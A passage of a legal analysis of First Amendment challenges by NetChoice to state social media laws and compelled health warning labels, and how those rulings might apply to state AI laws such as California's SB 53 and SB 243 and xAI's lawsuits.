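Judge Batchelder voted for Ohio because NetChoice had not established enough about what the law covered, so she did not have to decide whether social media harms children. Other judges have also avoided that question by ruling that a facial challenge was incomplete, that the regulated activity was not speech, that a law should stay in force during an appeal, or that NetChoice faced no imminent injury. A state can win on any of these grounds regardless of the quality of its studies.

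### Georgia and the missing list

On October 15, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit threw out Judge Totenberg's injunction against Georgia's parental-consent law. Judge Kevin Newsom, writing for a unanimous panel, applied *Moody*'s comparison of a law's valid and invalid applications. According to extracts that Reason published, he held that NetChoice had to supply "hard facts" for that comparison, or at least adequate briefing.

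NetChoice had named nine of its members as examples, including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and Dreamwidth, but had not listed all the members the law covered. It said the law also reached other companies' websites, but named none that host unprotected speech. That omission mattered because the law's invalid applications have to be compared with its valid ones. A state may require age checks on a site that consists largely of pornography, for example, so applying the law to such a site would be valid. At the hearing, two of the judges had considered requiring a closer look at which covered sites host material harmful to minors, Courthouse News reported.

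If Georgia's law is invalid for all nine companies NetChoice named and covers only three others, it is invalid for at least nine of 12, and NetChoice should win. If it covers 900 others, the nine are about 1 percent of the total, and the outcome depends on companies nobody has described. Even with a full list, a judge would have to decide how to count, because the Supreme Court didn't say in *Moody* whether Facebook is one application of the law or one for each user.

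In *Moody*, the Eleventh Circuit had neglected the less familiar applications, and Newsom wrote that his court had learned this lesson "the hard way".

Newsom also rejected two other grounds for blocking the law. Totenberg had found the law's requirement of "commercially reasonable" age checks too vague, but NetChoice had never made that claim, and a judge may not grant relief on a claim the plaintiff did not bring. NetChoice also argued that Section 230 overrides the limits on advertising to minors, but Newsom answered that those limits concern how platforms use personal data, not what their users post. None of these rulings depended on whether Georgia's psychiatrist was right that social media causes poor mental health.

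The day before, the same court had sided with Florida, finding that the state's law does not regulate content (The Straits Times, *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media*, 2026). Georgia's case is less settled and now returns to Totenberg. Georgia's attorney general called the ruling "a major win for Georgia families", while NetChoice said it was considering its next steps (Manins, *Georgia can limit minors’ social media accounts, judges say*, 2026). NetChoice could offer Totenberg a fuller record or ask her to block the law only for particular services.

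### California's Design Code and the ride-sharing problem

The Ninth Circuit had already ruled similarly on California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. After an appeals panel vacated most of Judge Freeman's first injunction in 2024, she blocked the whole act again. She reasoned that its definition of covered businesses was content-based, so every provision had to satisfy strict scrutiny. On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated most of the second injunction.

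The act applies to online services that children are likely to use, and a service qualifies if it meets any one of six indicators. Some indicators concern content, such as cartoons or music that appeals to children, while others depend only on how many children use the service. California argued that the act could therefore cover Lyft, Ticketmaster or Venmo regardless of what they publish. If it does, many of its applications might have little to do with speech.

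Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, acknowledged that few children might use ride-sharing or payment apps. The trial judge had made no findings on how many do, and the record did not contain that information. Smith held that NetChoice had to provide it.

Here, the court counted doubt about whether children use Venmo against the challenger, whereas the Supreme Court in *Brown* had counted doubt about whether violent games harmed children against California. The challenger can therefore lose before the evidence of harm matters.

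Smith conceded that describing every covered service might be a "daunting, if not impossible" task, a phrase from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*. But he found it a mystery how NetChoice expected to win without disclosing which platforms it believed the act covered. If NetChoice was mainly worried about social media companies, he wrote, it could have challenged the act as applied to some of them.

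Smith also lifted the block on the act's age-estimation rule. Freeman had assumed that companies would have to collect more personal data to estimate ages. But California had offered evidence of methods that require no new data, and a company can avoid estimating ages by giving every user the protections meant for children. Smith sent the issue back to Freeman to examine on a better record.

NetChoice kept its injunction against the limits on using children's data and on "dark patterns", also without a finding about harm. These provisions prohibited certain practices that were "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being. Smith thought the phrase could cover anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings, and that a company with millions of young users might be liable for the reaction of one. In 2023 Freeman had found that California's evidence did not connect many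 dark patterns to any harm. Once the court considered the provisions too vague, that evidence no longer mattered, because a better study could not establish how much lost sleep is "material".

California may not be able to enforce the rest of the act straight away, despite the ruling. The courts still have to decide whether the rest can stand without an already blocked provision that gave companies 90 days to correct violations. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the act could remain unenforced for some time, because the state had agreed to a temporary stay when NetChoice last renewed its challenge.

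### SB 976: is a personalised feed speech?

A state has to justify a law under the First Amendment only if the law affects speech. Judge Edward Davila of the Northern District of California explained in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) that a challenger must make a plausible claim that a law infringes its free-speech rights before the burden shifts to the state. If choosing posts for a feed is not speech, California does not need to show that feeds harm anyone.

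That case concerned SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act. Without a parent's consent, the law bars platforms from giving minors feeds that select other people's posts using data about the user. It exempts feeds based on explicit requests, so a platform could show a teenager football videos because she asked for them, but not because she had watched them before.

NetChoice sued in November 2024, and Davila ruled on December 31, the day before the law was due to take effect. He blocked parts of it but not the restriction on feeds. On September 9, 2025, the Ninth Circuit agreed with him on every provision NetChoice had appealed except the rule on like counts.

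| Provision | Result after the 2025 appeal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parental consent for personalised feeds | Not blocked | NetChoice had not shown how many of the covered feeds were expressive |
| No notifications at night or during school | Blocked; state did not appeal | Other websites could still send them |
| Annual report on minors' use | Blocked; state did not appeal | Compelled speech |
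| Like counts hidden by default | Blocked | Content-based, and not the least restrictive option |
| Minors' accounts private by default | Not blocked | Content-neutral, and a logical way to protect mental health |
| Age checks from 2027 | Too early to decide | The state had not yet written the regulations |

The judges did not need to settle the scientific dispute even where they applied First Amendment scrutiny. They upheld the rule on private accounts because it logically served the state's aim. They rejected the rule on like counts because an earlier decision required them to find that it was more restrictive than necessary.

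The dispute over feeds arose because *Moody* did not decide whether a platform is expressing itself when its algorithm responds only to users' behaviour. Judge Davila doubted that it is. The Ninth Circuit said that some feeds may be expressive and others not, and that NetChoice had not supplied the facts needed to tell which were.

NetChoice also challenged the restriction as applied to its members. The appeals court held that NetChoice could not bring that challenge on their behalf, because a judge would have to examine each company's algorithm and the companies were not parties to the case. In its *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025), NetChoice objected to that ruling and argued that the court had given judges no workable test for deciding when a feed is expressive.

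Meta, Google and TikTok then sued in their own names, and on August 5, 2026, Davila refused to block the restriction for them too. They had not shown that their feeds "convey an expressive message or reflect human editorial judgment", according to MLex's *Meta, TikTok, Google denied injunction against Calif. social-media addiction law* (2026). Swift's *Google, TikTok, Meta lose bid to block California 'addictive feed' law* (2026) reports that he reasoned that the companies used predictive models to find whatever would keep each person engaged, and compared the algorithms to a mirror.

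The order also lets California enforce two related default settings, according to PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors feeds are not protected*. One limits a minor's daily time on a personalised feed, and the other makes a non-personalised feed the default. In his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026), the judge mentioned the Surgeon General's concerns when describing why California passed the law. But he did not need to decide whether research supported them, because he concluded that the feeds were not protected speech.

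The mirror comparison is strongest for a system that would show a user anything that held her attention, from cooking to conspiracy theories, because such a system doesn't obviously express anyone's view. But a bookseller who stocks whatever sold well last month is still choosing books. Many platforms also combine predictions with their own rules, such as demoting posts that contain bullying, so a court needs a way to decide how much human judgment is enough to count as expression.

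Treating the feed as a machine's output also overlooks minors' right to receive most of the posts in it, which are other people's speech. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, objected that the ruling would make it harder for minors to find lawful content they enjoy. California can answer that minors can still search for the same posts. They would still face some burden, though a smaller one than under a law that bars them from having accounts.

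Davila later refused to block the law while the companies appealed, because they had not shown that complying in the meantime would cause irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026).

### Mississippi and the Supreme Court's emergency order

Mississippi passed HB 1126 in 2024, after a teenager who was sexually extorted on Instagram died by suicide. The law requires social media sites to make reasonable efforts to verify users' ages, get a parent's consent before giving a minor an account, and try to keep minors away from harmful material. Sites can face criminal penalties and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

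Judge Halil Suleyman Ozerden first blocked the law in July 2024, when *Moody* was too new for him to apply. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit vacated that injunction and told him to work out which services the law covered and compare its valid and invalid applications. NetChoice responded by adding a challenge to the law as applied to eight of its members.

That worked, at least in the trial court. The state argued that NetChoice had not shown how the law would affect even one platform, but in his second ruling Ozerden thought declarations from YouTube, Nextdoor, Dreamwidth and NetChoice's general counsel were enough for this stage of the case. He accepted that Mississippi might have a compelling interest in protecting minors, but found that it could have used less restrictive means, since parents already had many tools for supervising their children online. This time he blocked the law only for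 the eight members.

On July 17, 2025, the Fifth Circuit suspended the new injunction in a brief order, and NetChoice asked the Supreme Court to restore it. NetChoice argued that Mississippi should not be allowed to enforce the law before any judge had explained why it was constitutional. The state's attorney general, Lynn Fitch, replied that other sites had been subject to the law for more than a year, and that NetChoice had not identified anyone who had trouble using them.

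The Supreme Court refused to block the law on August 14 without giving reasons (Howe, *Supreme Court allows restrictions on children's access to social media*, 2025). Only Justice Kavanaugh explained his vote, writing that the law was probably unconstitutional under the Court's precedents but that the balance of harms did not clearly favour NetChoice.

Kavanaugh's opinion is hard to reconcile with the way courts usually treat free-speech claims. In his 2024 order on SB 976, Davila cited a long-standing rule that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly counts as irreparable harm, and explained that a likely violation weighs heavily in favour of an injunction. Kavanaugh's opinion was only three paragraphs long, which left him little room to explain what more NetChoice should have shown.

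States can cite the result and NetChoice can cite Kavanaugh's reasoning, but neither shows whether social media harms teenagers or whether HB 1126 would help them. The order still has practical effects. AEI's *Restricting Minors Access to Social Media* objected that stays in Mississippi and Florida let laws take effect before an appeals court had decided whether trial judges were right to block them.

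### Tennessee and the threat that had not come

In June 2025, a federal judge refused to block Tennessee's parental-consent law, which had been in force for months. The judge saw no imminent harm to NetChoice's members, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Appellee's Brief*. The attorney general had taken no steps to enforce the law, and the state says he has to notify a company before he does. The judge told NetChoice it could file another request if the attorney general threatened to enforce the law.

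Tennessee had filed more evidence of harm than Utah had. Its exhibits included the Surgeon General's advisory, an excerpt from Haidt's work and a declaration by Kristopher Kaliebe, the psychiatrist who also testified for Georgia. Tennessee claimed in its brief that emergency-room admissions for self-harm among girls aged 10 to 14 had risen by 281 percent since 2010, while Florida and 30 other states cited 411 percent in the Ohio appeal. The two figures may cover different years or use different data, but the judge didn't need to resolve the difference to find that NetChoice faced no imminent harm.

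A court order is meant to prevent an injury, so it is reasonable to ask whether the company faces one. A company can suffer a loss even if the attorney general never contacts it. It has to turn away teenagers whose parents don't consent, or else risk penalties for everything it does before a court rules. A promise of advance notice reduces the risk of penalties but not the loss of teenage users.

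On appeal, Tennessee relied partly on the Supreme Court's order in the Mississippi case. It also argued that its law regulates contracts and doesn't prevent anyone from accessing speech, since minors can still watch YouTube without an account. In late August 2026, the Sixth Circuit revived NetChoice's request to block the law but did not grant it, MediaPost reported.

NetChoice's next attempt may be harder in one respect, because two Sixth Circuit judges held in the Ohio case that it could not assert the rights of its members' young users. Unless the Supreme Court rejects that view, NetChoice will probably have to base its Tennessee case on the companies' own rights. *Moody* still requires it to show how far the Tennessee law reaches.

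### Should the challenger have to build the record?

Under both *Brown* and *Turner*, the state has to produce evidence that a harm is real. But the rulings in this section first require the challenger to produce evidence about which services a law covers, how their algorithms work, or what the challenger will lose while the case is pending. If the challenger can't, the state may win without proving harm.

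There is a good case for this, because a successful facial challenge can block a law for everyone, including services the state could lawfully apply it to, and a court should know what it is blocking. NetChoice is also well placed to know which of its members a law covers. It was a party in *Moody* and had two years to prepare before the Georgia ruling. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported California in the Design Code case, called the result a rebuke to a group that kept bringing broad challenges without the necessary evidence (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity*, 2026).

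The rulings may also help legislatures write better laws. Ariel Fox Johnson, a lawyer who filed a brief supporting California for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, sees the Ninth Circuit's decisions as a possible model (Johnson, *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, 2026). For instance, a law whose coverage depends on how many children use a service is less likely to count as content-based than one that exempts news and sports.

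The main objection to the standard is that nobody can describe every website a broad law might reach. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California’s Kids Code Once Again* (2026) called the standard nearly impossible to meet, and the Ninth Circuit admitted that it might be unrealistic. NetChoice can ask its members for declarations, but it has no similar relationship with the thousands of companies outside its membership. States have a comparable problem proving harm, because the platforms hold much of the data.

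The standard may also let a legislature protect a questionable law by making it vaguer and broader. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), noted that the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 976's rule on like counts without a detailed record, because it assumed the rule worked the same way everywhere. Yet the court demanded such a record for feeds. The rule on like counts covered "the number of likes or other forms of feedback". If the legislature had written only "feedback", the comment suggests, the court might have asked for a full survey of the websites affected and left the rule in force.

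The comment proposes to solve this by applying *Moody* strictly to every provision, but that would make facial challenges even harder. Asking whether the differences between services matter would be more sensible. They may not matter much for a parental-consent law, as Judge Ritz concluded in the Ohio case. A judge would not need to know how each site's algorithm works, but would still need to know whether the law covered many sites that host little protected speech. If a law restricts the algorithms themselves, the differences could decide the case.

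Even then, it is fair to expect NetChoice to list the covered services its own members run. It didn't do that in Georgia, which is harder to excuse than not describing the rest of the internet.

A challenge limited to particular companies avoids much of the problem, as it did in Mississippi, but a trade association cannot always bring one. In California, the companies had to sue over their feeds themselves. Meta and Google can afford to do that in state after state, but a small site such as Dreamwidth may not. A narrower victory also protects fewer people. Ozerden's second injunction covered eight companies and left the law in force for every other site.

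States that win on these grounds have not necessarily won the case. If NetChoice returns to Totenberg with a complete list, or a company sues over its own service, Georgia may still have to defend its evidence and explain why requiring parental consent would help. But the law can be in effect in the meantime. A Mississippi teenager who was 16 when the Supreme Court declined to intervene in August 2025 will be 18 by August 2027 and no longer need a parent's consent, however the courts rule.

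## Can a state require platforms to display a contested health warning?

A warning label requirement avoids some of the problems that defeated other state laws, because it doesn't take away anyone's account or require parental consent. But it forces the platform to deliver a message it disagrees with, and the First Amendment also protects a right not to speak.

Scientific disagreement affects warning requirements differently from speech restrictions. A state that restricts speech has to show that the harm is real, and under *Turner* it can do so even if some studies find no harm. A state that requires a warning may have to show much less, perhaps only that the warning is accurate. But if reputable scientists dispute what the warning says, the state can lose the most lenient test even if its own studies are good, so the wording matters a great deal.

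### The *Zauderer* rule

Courts usually treat compelled speech as content-based and apply strict scrutiny. The main exception is commercial speech, which at its core does no more than propose a transaction. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, and most readers would not have known that fees and costs were different. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to tell them about the costs.

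Under *Zauderer*, a state can require a commercial disclosure that is purely factual and uncontroversial, as long as it is reasonably related to a government interest and not unduly burdensome. This test is close to rational-basis review. Other required statements face stricter tests.

| Required statement | Test | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial, factual and uncontroversial | *Zauderer* | A reasonable relation to its interest and no undue burden |
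| Commercial, but disputed or a matter of opinion | Intermediate scrutiny | That the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Not commercial | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and the least restrictive means |

The Supreme Court limited *Zauderer* in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed centres to disclose in their advertisements that they were unlicensed, in as many as 13 languages. The Court thought this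 disclosure could drown out a centre's own message, such as a billboard reading "Choose Life".

The Court added that it did not question "health and safety warnings long considered permissible". States rely on that sentence, although warnings about social media are too new to fit that description.

### Does "uncontroversial" concern the facts or the politics?

The *NIFLA* notice was true but concerned a bitterly disputed subject, and lower courts have interpreted the decision differently. In a 2019 case about safety notices for mobile phones, the Ninth Circuit held that a statement is not controversial merely because someone can tie it to a controversial issue. On that view, a state may require an accurate statement about a divisive subject.

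The Fifth Circuit set a stricter test in 2024. It required that the statement's truth not be open to good-faith scientific dispute and that the statement not be integral to a live political or moral debate. The court rejected health warnings that Texas sought to require on pornographic websites. The Supreme Court later upheld the same law's age checks in *Paxton*.

The political half of that test is hard to apply fairly because a company could make a warning more controversial by campaigning against it, even if the science were settled. The scientific half has a similar weakness, since an industry can pay for studies that create doubt. But a judge can at least ask whether the doubters are reputable and acting in good faith.

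Cigarette warnings pass even the Fifth Circuit's test. In the same year, that court held in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA* that a new set of federal warnings was factual and uncontroversial. The evidence behind them is far stronger than the evidence about social media. Smokers, for example, have roughly ten times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers. Even so, the first warning on American cigarette packets, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous".

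Vivek Murthy cited the tobacco example in June 2024, when he called for a Surgeon General's warning label on social media. FOX 9's *Minnesota being sued by tech lobbyist group over social media warning label* also compared his proposal to cigarette labels. Murthy wanted the label to state that social media is associated with significant mental health harms for adolescents, which is a weaker claim than saying it causes them. Congress would have had to pass a law to require his label, but states could write their own.

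### Colorado's notices to minors

Colorado had passed its own law earlier in 2024. It required social media platforms with more than 100,000 active users in the state to give users under 18 information about how social media affects the developing brain and young people's health. The information had to be based on peer-reviewed articles or on sources in a research collection that the state's education department was setting up.

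A platform could either design its own notices, guided by standards from the state's chief information officer, or show a pop-up. The pop-up had to appear once a minor had spent an hour on the platform in a day, or was using it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and repeat at least every 30 minutes. A child who used an app for three hours after school could see it five times. Penalties ran up to $20,000 per violation, and each affected user counted as a separate violation.

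On November 6, 2025, eight weeks before the law was due to take effect, federal judge William Martínez blocked the requirement in *NetChoice v. Weiser*. In his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he acknowledged that the record was thin. The chief information officer had not yet published any sample messages, so there was no official wording to compare with the research. Colorado called the required information factual and uncontroversial, but the judge's opinion does not discuss any studies of social media and health.

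He did not need to, because he concluded that the notices were not commercial speech, which ruled out *Zauderer*. The law would make companies give opinions on a subject of "significant social, political, and scientific concern". He also applied three factors that the Supreme Court uses in close cases, finding that the notices were not advertisements, that they concerned social media in general rather than a particular product, and that companies had a financial reason not to display them.

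The last of these points is too broad. No company wants to frighten off its customers, so the same reasoning would make a cigarette warning non-commercial. Martínez gave a more persuasive answer to Colorado's claim that the whole relationship between a platform and its users is commercial because users exchange their attention and data for the service. Newspapers also sell their readers' attention to advertisers, and that does not make their articles commercial speech.

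Applying strict scrutiny, Martínez accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in telling young people about the risks of excessive use. The law failed because the state could have informed them itself or encouraged companies to do so voluntarily. It was already building a public collection of research. Colorado replied that a school lesson cannot replace a notice at the moment of use. This is plausible, but the state offered no evidence, and Martínez doubted that a modest advantage would be enough anyway.

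By this reasoning, almost any compelled warning would fail strict scrutiny, because a government can nearly always publish its own message. The main dispute in a label case is therefore whether strict scrutiny applies.

NetChoice lost in Georgia because of the *Moody* comparison but had little difficulty with it in Colorado. The Colorado law imposed the same duty to speak on every covered platform, so Martínez did not need to know how each platform's feed worked.

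Law professor Eric Goldman (2025), in *Colorado’s Mandatory Social Media “Warning Labels” Are Unconstitutional*, expected the case to go to the Tenth Circuit next. As of July 2026, however, NetChoice's timeline (2025) ended with the injunction and listed no appeal.

### Minnesota's "some studies" label

Minnesota passed a broader law in June 2025. Platforms with more than 10,000 monthly account holders in the state must show the warning to all users, adults as well as children, every time they open the service. The warning stays on the screen until the user leaves or acknowledges the potential for harm and chooses to continue. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) described Minnesota as the first state to require mental-health warnings on social media, although Colorado had passed its narrower law a year earlier.

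Minnesota's health department writes the warning text. Its first version, from February 2026, was a set of labels that filled four pages. One label, reproduced by MPR News (2026), warned that an app might repeatedly show upsetting content "which may negatively affect your mental health". NetChoice sued on April 29. On June 1 the department replaced the labels with a single message, which opens by stating that Minnesota requires it. The message then states that "some studies have shown" a link between too much social media use and symptoms such as anxiety and depression. It also mentions "harm" to people's sleep, eating and body image, and gives a crisis line number.

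The new wording is accurate, and therefore easier to defend, because some studies have found such links. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Brief in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) concedes that researchers have not definitively proved causation, but argues that the correlation itself is uncontroversial and that the label claims nothing more. It cites an appeals court ruling on a suicide prevention pamphlet that a Maryland county made gun shops hand out. The pamphlet described access to a gun as a risk factor for suicide, and the court accepted it as factual.

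NetChoice (2026), opposing the state's motion, replied that a government could compel almost any message by putting "studies say" in front of it. It argued that an accurate summary of a paper claiming the earth is flat would not be an uncontroversial statement about the earth. NetChoice also objected that the label leaves out which studies it refers to, how large the links are, how much use is "too much", and whether other studies disagree.

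The flat-earth comparison is unfair, since much of the research on social media is serious, but the underlying objection is a good one. In the earlier example of bullied teenagers, heavy users were twice as likely to be depressed even though social media had no effect on them. A label reporting that link would be true, but most people would take it to mean that using the app less would help. Minnesota's label invites the same inference, because "harm" to sleep implies a cause, and so does making users acknowledge a potential for harm before they continue.

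The two sides also disagree about whether the label is commercial speech. Minnesota compares signing in to a purchase, because platforms' terms of service give users access in exchange for seeing advertisements. NetChoice answers that someone who opens X to read a senator's latest post is not making a purchase. Even if Minnesota wins that argument, the court may not apply the lenient test. In December 2025 a federal judge in Colorado treated a required health label for gas stoves as commercial speech, but found it controversial because scientists disagreed about the risks.

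NetChoice also objects that the label covers too many services. Nextdoor and Pinterest would have to display a warning based largely on research about other platforms. NetChoice compared this to putting a warning on *Mario Kart* because of studies of *Grand Theft Auto*. This is a serious problem for the state because the Supreme Court objected in *NIFLA* to a notice that did not concern the clinics' own services.

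Minnesota's most distinctive argument is that the public needs the label because the companies have misled people. *Zauderer* itself concerned a misleading advertisement. The state's brief cites Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who told senators in 2024 that most of the scientific evidence did not support a proven link between social media and mental health. That remark alone is weak evidence of deception, because the National Academies had recently reached a similar conclusion about causation across the whole population.

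The brief's account of an internal Meta study is more damaging. In 2019, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. A staff researcher concluded that the study showed a causal effect, but Meta ended the project, according to court filings that Reuters reported. The brief also cites a March 2026 jury verdict that Meta had misled the public about its platforms' safety, which carried a $375 million penalty. This evidence could support requiring a disclosure from Meta, but it does little to justify requiring the same label on Nextdoor.

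The judge cannot settle these factual disputes yet. Minnesota has asked her to dismiss the case, and in deciding that request she must accept NetChoice's factual allegations as true, including that the science is contested. A ruling for NetChoice would therefore let the case continue but would not establish that the label is unconstitutional.

The law was on hold on July 1, its start date (Hoggard, 2026, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*). In August the state was still seeking dismissal, arguing that there was "little risk that the Act will chill speech" (MediaPost, 2026, *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate*). The court had not ruled on the motion by then.

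### New York and California

NetChoice sued on November 13, 2026, to block New York's label law, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The law applies to platforms with potentially addictive features, according to CNA's *New York sued over law requiring social media 'warning label'* (2026). *Tech group challenges New York’s social media warning law* (2026) reported that platforms must show the warnings by default unless they reasonably determine that a user is over 17. NetChoice compares the law to Colorado's in its complaint, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

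The New York judge will have to follow the Second Circuit, whose past decisions help both sides. In 2009 it upheld a rule requiring restaurants to post calorie counts. In a 2025 case about a New York law on "hateful conduct" online, it distinguished between requiring platforms to disclose their own moderation policies, which a state may be able to do, and requiring them to take a position on what counts as hateful, which would burden their speech. A warning written by the state looks more like the second requirement. But New York can argue that its warning concerns features the platform has chosen to use, much as a calorie count concerns the restaurant's own food. That comparison would require good evidence about those features, but most of the research measures time spent on social media as a whole.

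California has also passed a label law. As the bill stood in 2025, platforms would have to show the warning when a user first opened the service and again after three hours of use, according to The New York Sun's *‘Big Tech’ Sues To Stop Colorado Law*. That would interrupt users less often than Minnesota's label, so California's is easier to defend against the charge that it drowns out the platform's own speech. NetChoice has challenged California's labels too, according to the case list on its website, where Foster (2026) announced the New York suit in *NetChoice Sues New York*.

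## How far do these rulings carry over to AI safety statutes?

The NetChoice cases are a good guide to how courts would treat challenges to laws on chatbots and children, but a weaker one for laws on frontier models, the most powerful AI systems. Both kinds of AI law involve new technology, disputed research and an industry that sues early, but the frontier-model laws so far mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents. Companies have also started to challenge AI laws directly, and one of those cases, over a California disclosure law, is now a closer guide to the frontier-model laws than any suit about social media accounts.

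### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law does not require an outside audit or let the state stop a release.

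New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators originally passed would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, deals with harm to individual users. As enacted in October 2025, it requires operators to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users in danger to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Users can sue over violations that injure them.

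### The first lawsuits over AI laws

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has brought three of the main challenges. The most important one is to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the data they use to train generative AI. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, January 2026) describes the law as modest on its face but the suit as worth following for the constitutional arguments it previews.

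xAI argued that California's law on disclosing AI training data forced it to reveal trade secrets. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026), it also called the law "content- and viewpoint-based", which would require strict scrutiny. In March 2026 the trial judge refused to block the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quoted his criticism that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. NetChoice lost in Georgia for a similar reason, but xAI had less excuse because it could have described its own training data.

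The judge in xAI v. Bonta decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, so AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* overstates the decision by calling it the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the level of scrutiny is again the main dispute. The trial judge used an intermediate test, xAI wants strict scrutiny, and California wants rational-basis review, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A broad ruling for xAI could threaten the disclosure duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* warns that it could weaken transparency laws across the country. A spokesperson for one of the groups supporting California told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was probably low.

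California argues that its AI disclosure law serves an important interest in giving the public information, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The state has not had to prove that secret training data harmed anyone. If the Ninth Circuit finds the interest in public information sufficient, California can win without any study of harm.

In the second suit, xAI challenged a Colorado law that required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*) and that the law would force it to change how it trained its chatbot, Grok, and the answers Grok gave users (Baker Botts, *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, 2026). The US Justice Department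 joined the case and added an argument under the Equal Protection Clause. LexisNexis (2026) describes this as the administration's first formal challenge to a state AI law.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) counts the Colorado case as the first legal victory for the department's AI Litigation Task Force. But HR Dive reported that the court paused enforcement because both sides asked it to. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed the law by July. The case therefore offers more evidence about political pressure than about the First Amendment.

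On July 27, 2026, xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which add realistic nudity to pictures of people. The law, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, took effect five days later. xAI asked for emergency relief on July 29, but the judge refused, partly because the company had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that in September he also denied a preliminary injunction, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of harms favoured the state.

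The company appealed to the Eighth Circuit, which also has the Nebraska social media case. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, expects the appeal to address what an AI company must know or intend before a state can hold it liable. This question also arose in Arkansas, where Judge Brooks objected to punishing platforms for harms they should have foreseen.

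In September 2026 a federal judge blocked Montana from enforcing its law on political deepfakes against a political committee and its treasurer, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The committee had altered photographs of candidates, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. The judge accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but found that the law was not narrowly tailored. Courts in Arkansas and Virginia had ruled similarly on social media laws.

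None of the reported rulings in the xAI cases depended on a choice between rival studies. The xAI cases concern laws more like SB 53, but the NetChoice cases remain the better source on how judges handle disputed research.

Congress could also make some of the state cases irrelevant. A bipartisan draft bill in the House would require large developers to address "catastrophic" risks and bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

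### Chatbots and children

Laws on companion chatbots raise many of the same questions as the social media laws. The users are often the same teenagers, and the alleged harms include suicide and addiction. The private firm representing Kentucky in its chatbot lawsuit also had a leading role in the social media addiction cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

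A court would probably treat some parts of SB 243 differently from others. A notice that a chatbot is an AI is accurate, concerns the operator's own product, and is not scientifically disputed, so it should pass the lenient *Zauderer* test if a court considered it commercial speech. SB 243 also requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. That disclosure is closer to Minnesota's social media label, although "may not be suitable" is a weaker claim than a link to depression.

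The suicide protocol is harder to classify. Whether it applies depends on the subject of a conversation, just as Texas's filtering duty depended on the subject of a post. But filtering a post silences the person who wrote it, and no person writes a chatbot's reply, so a state would avoid one of the main objections to the Texas law. It would still have to address the company's claim that the chatbot's words are the company's own speech, as well as users' right to receive information.

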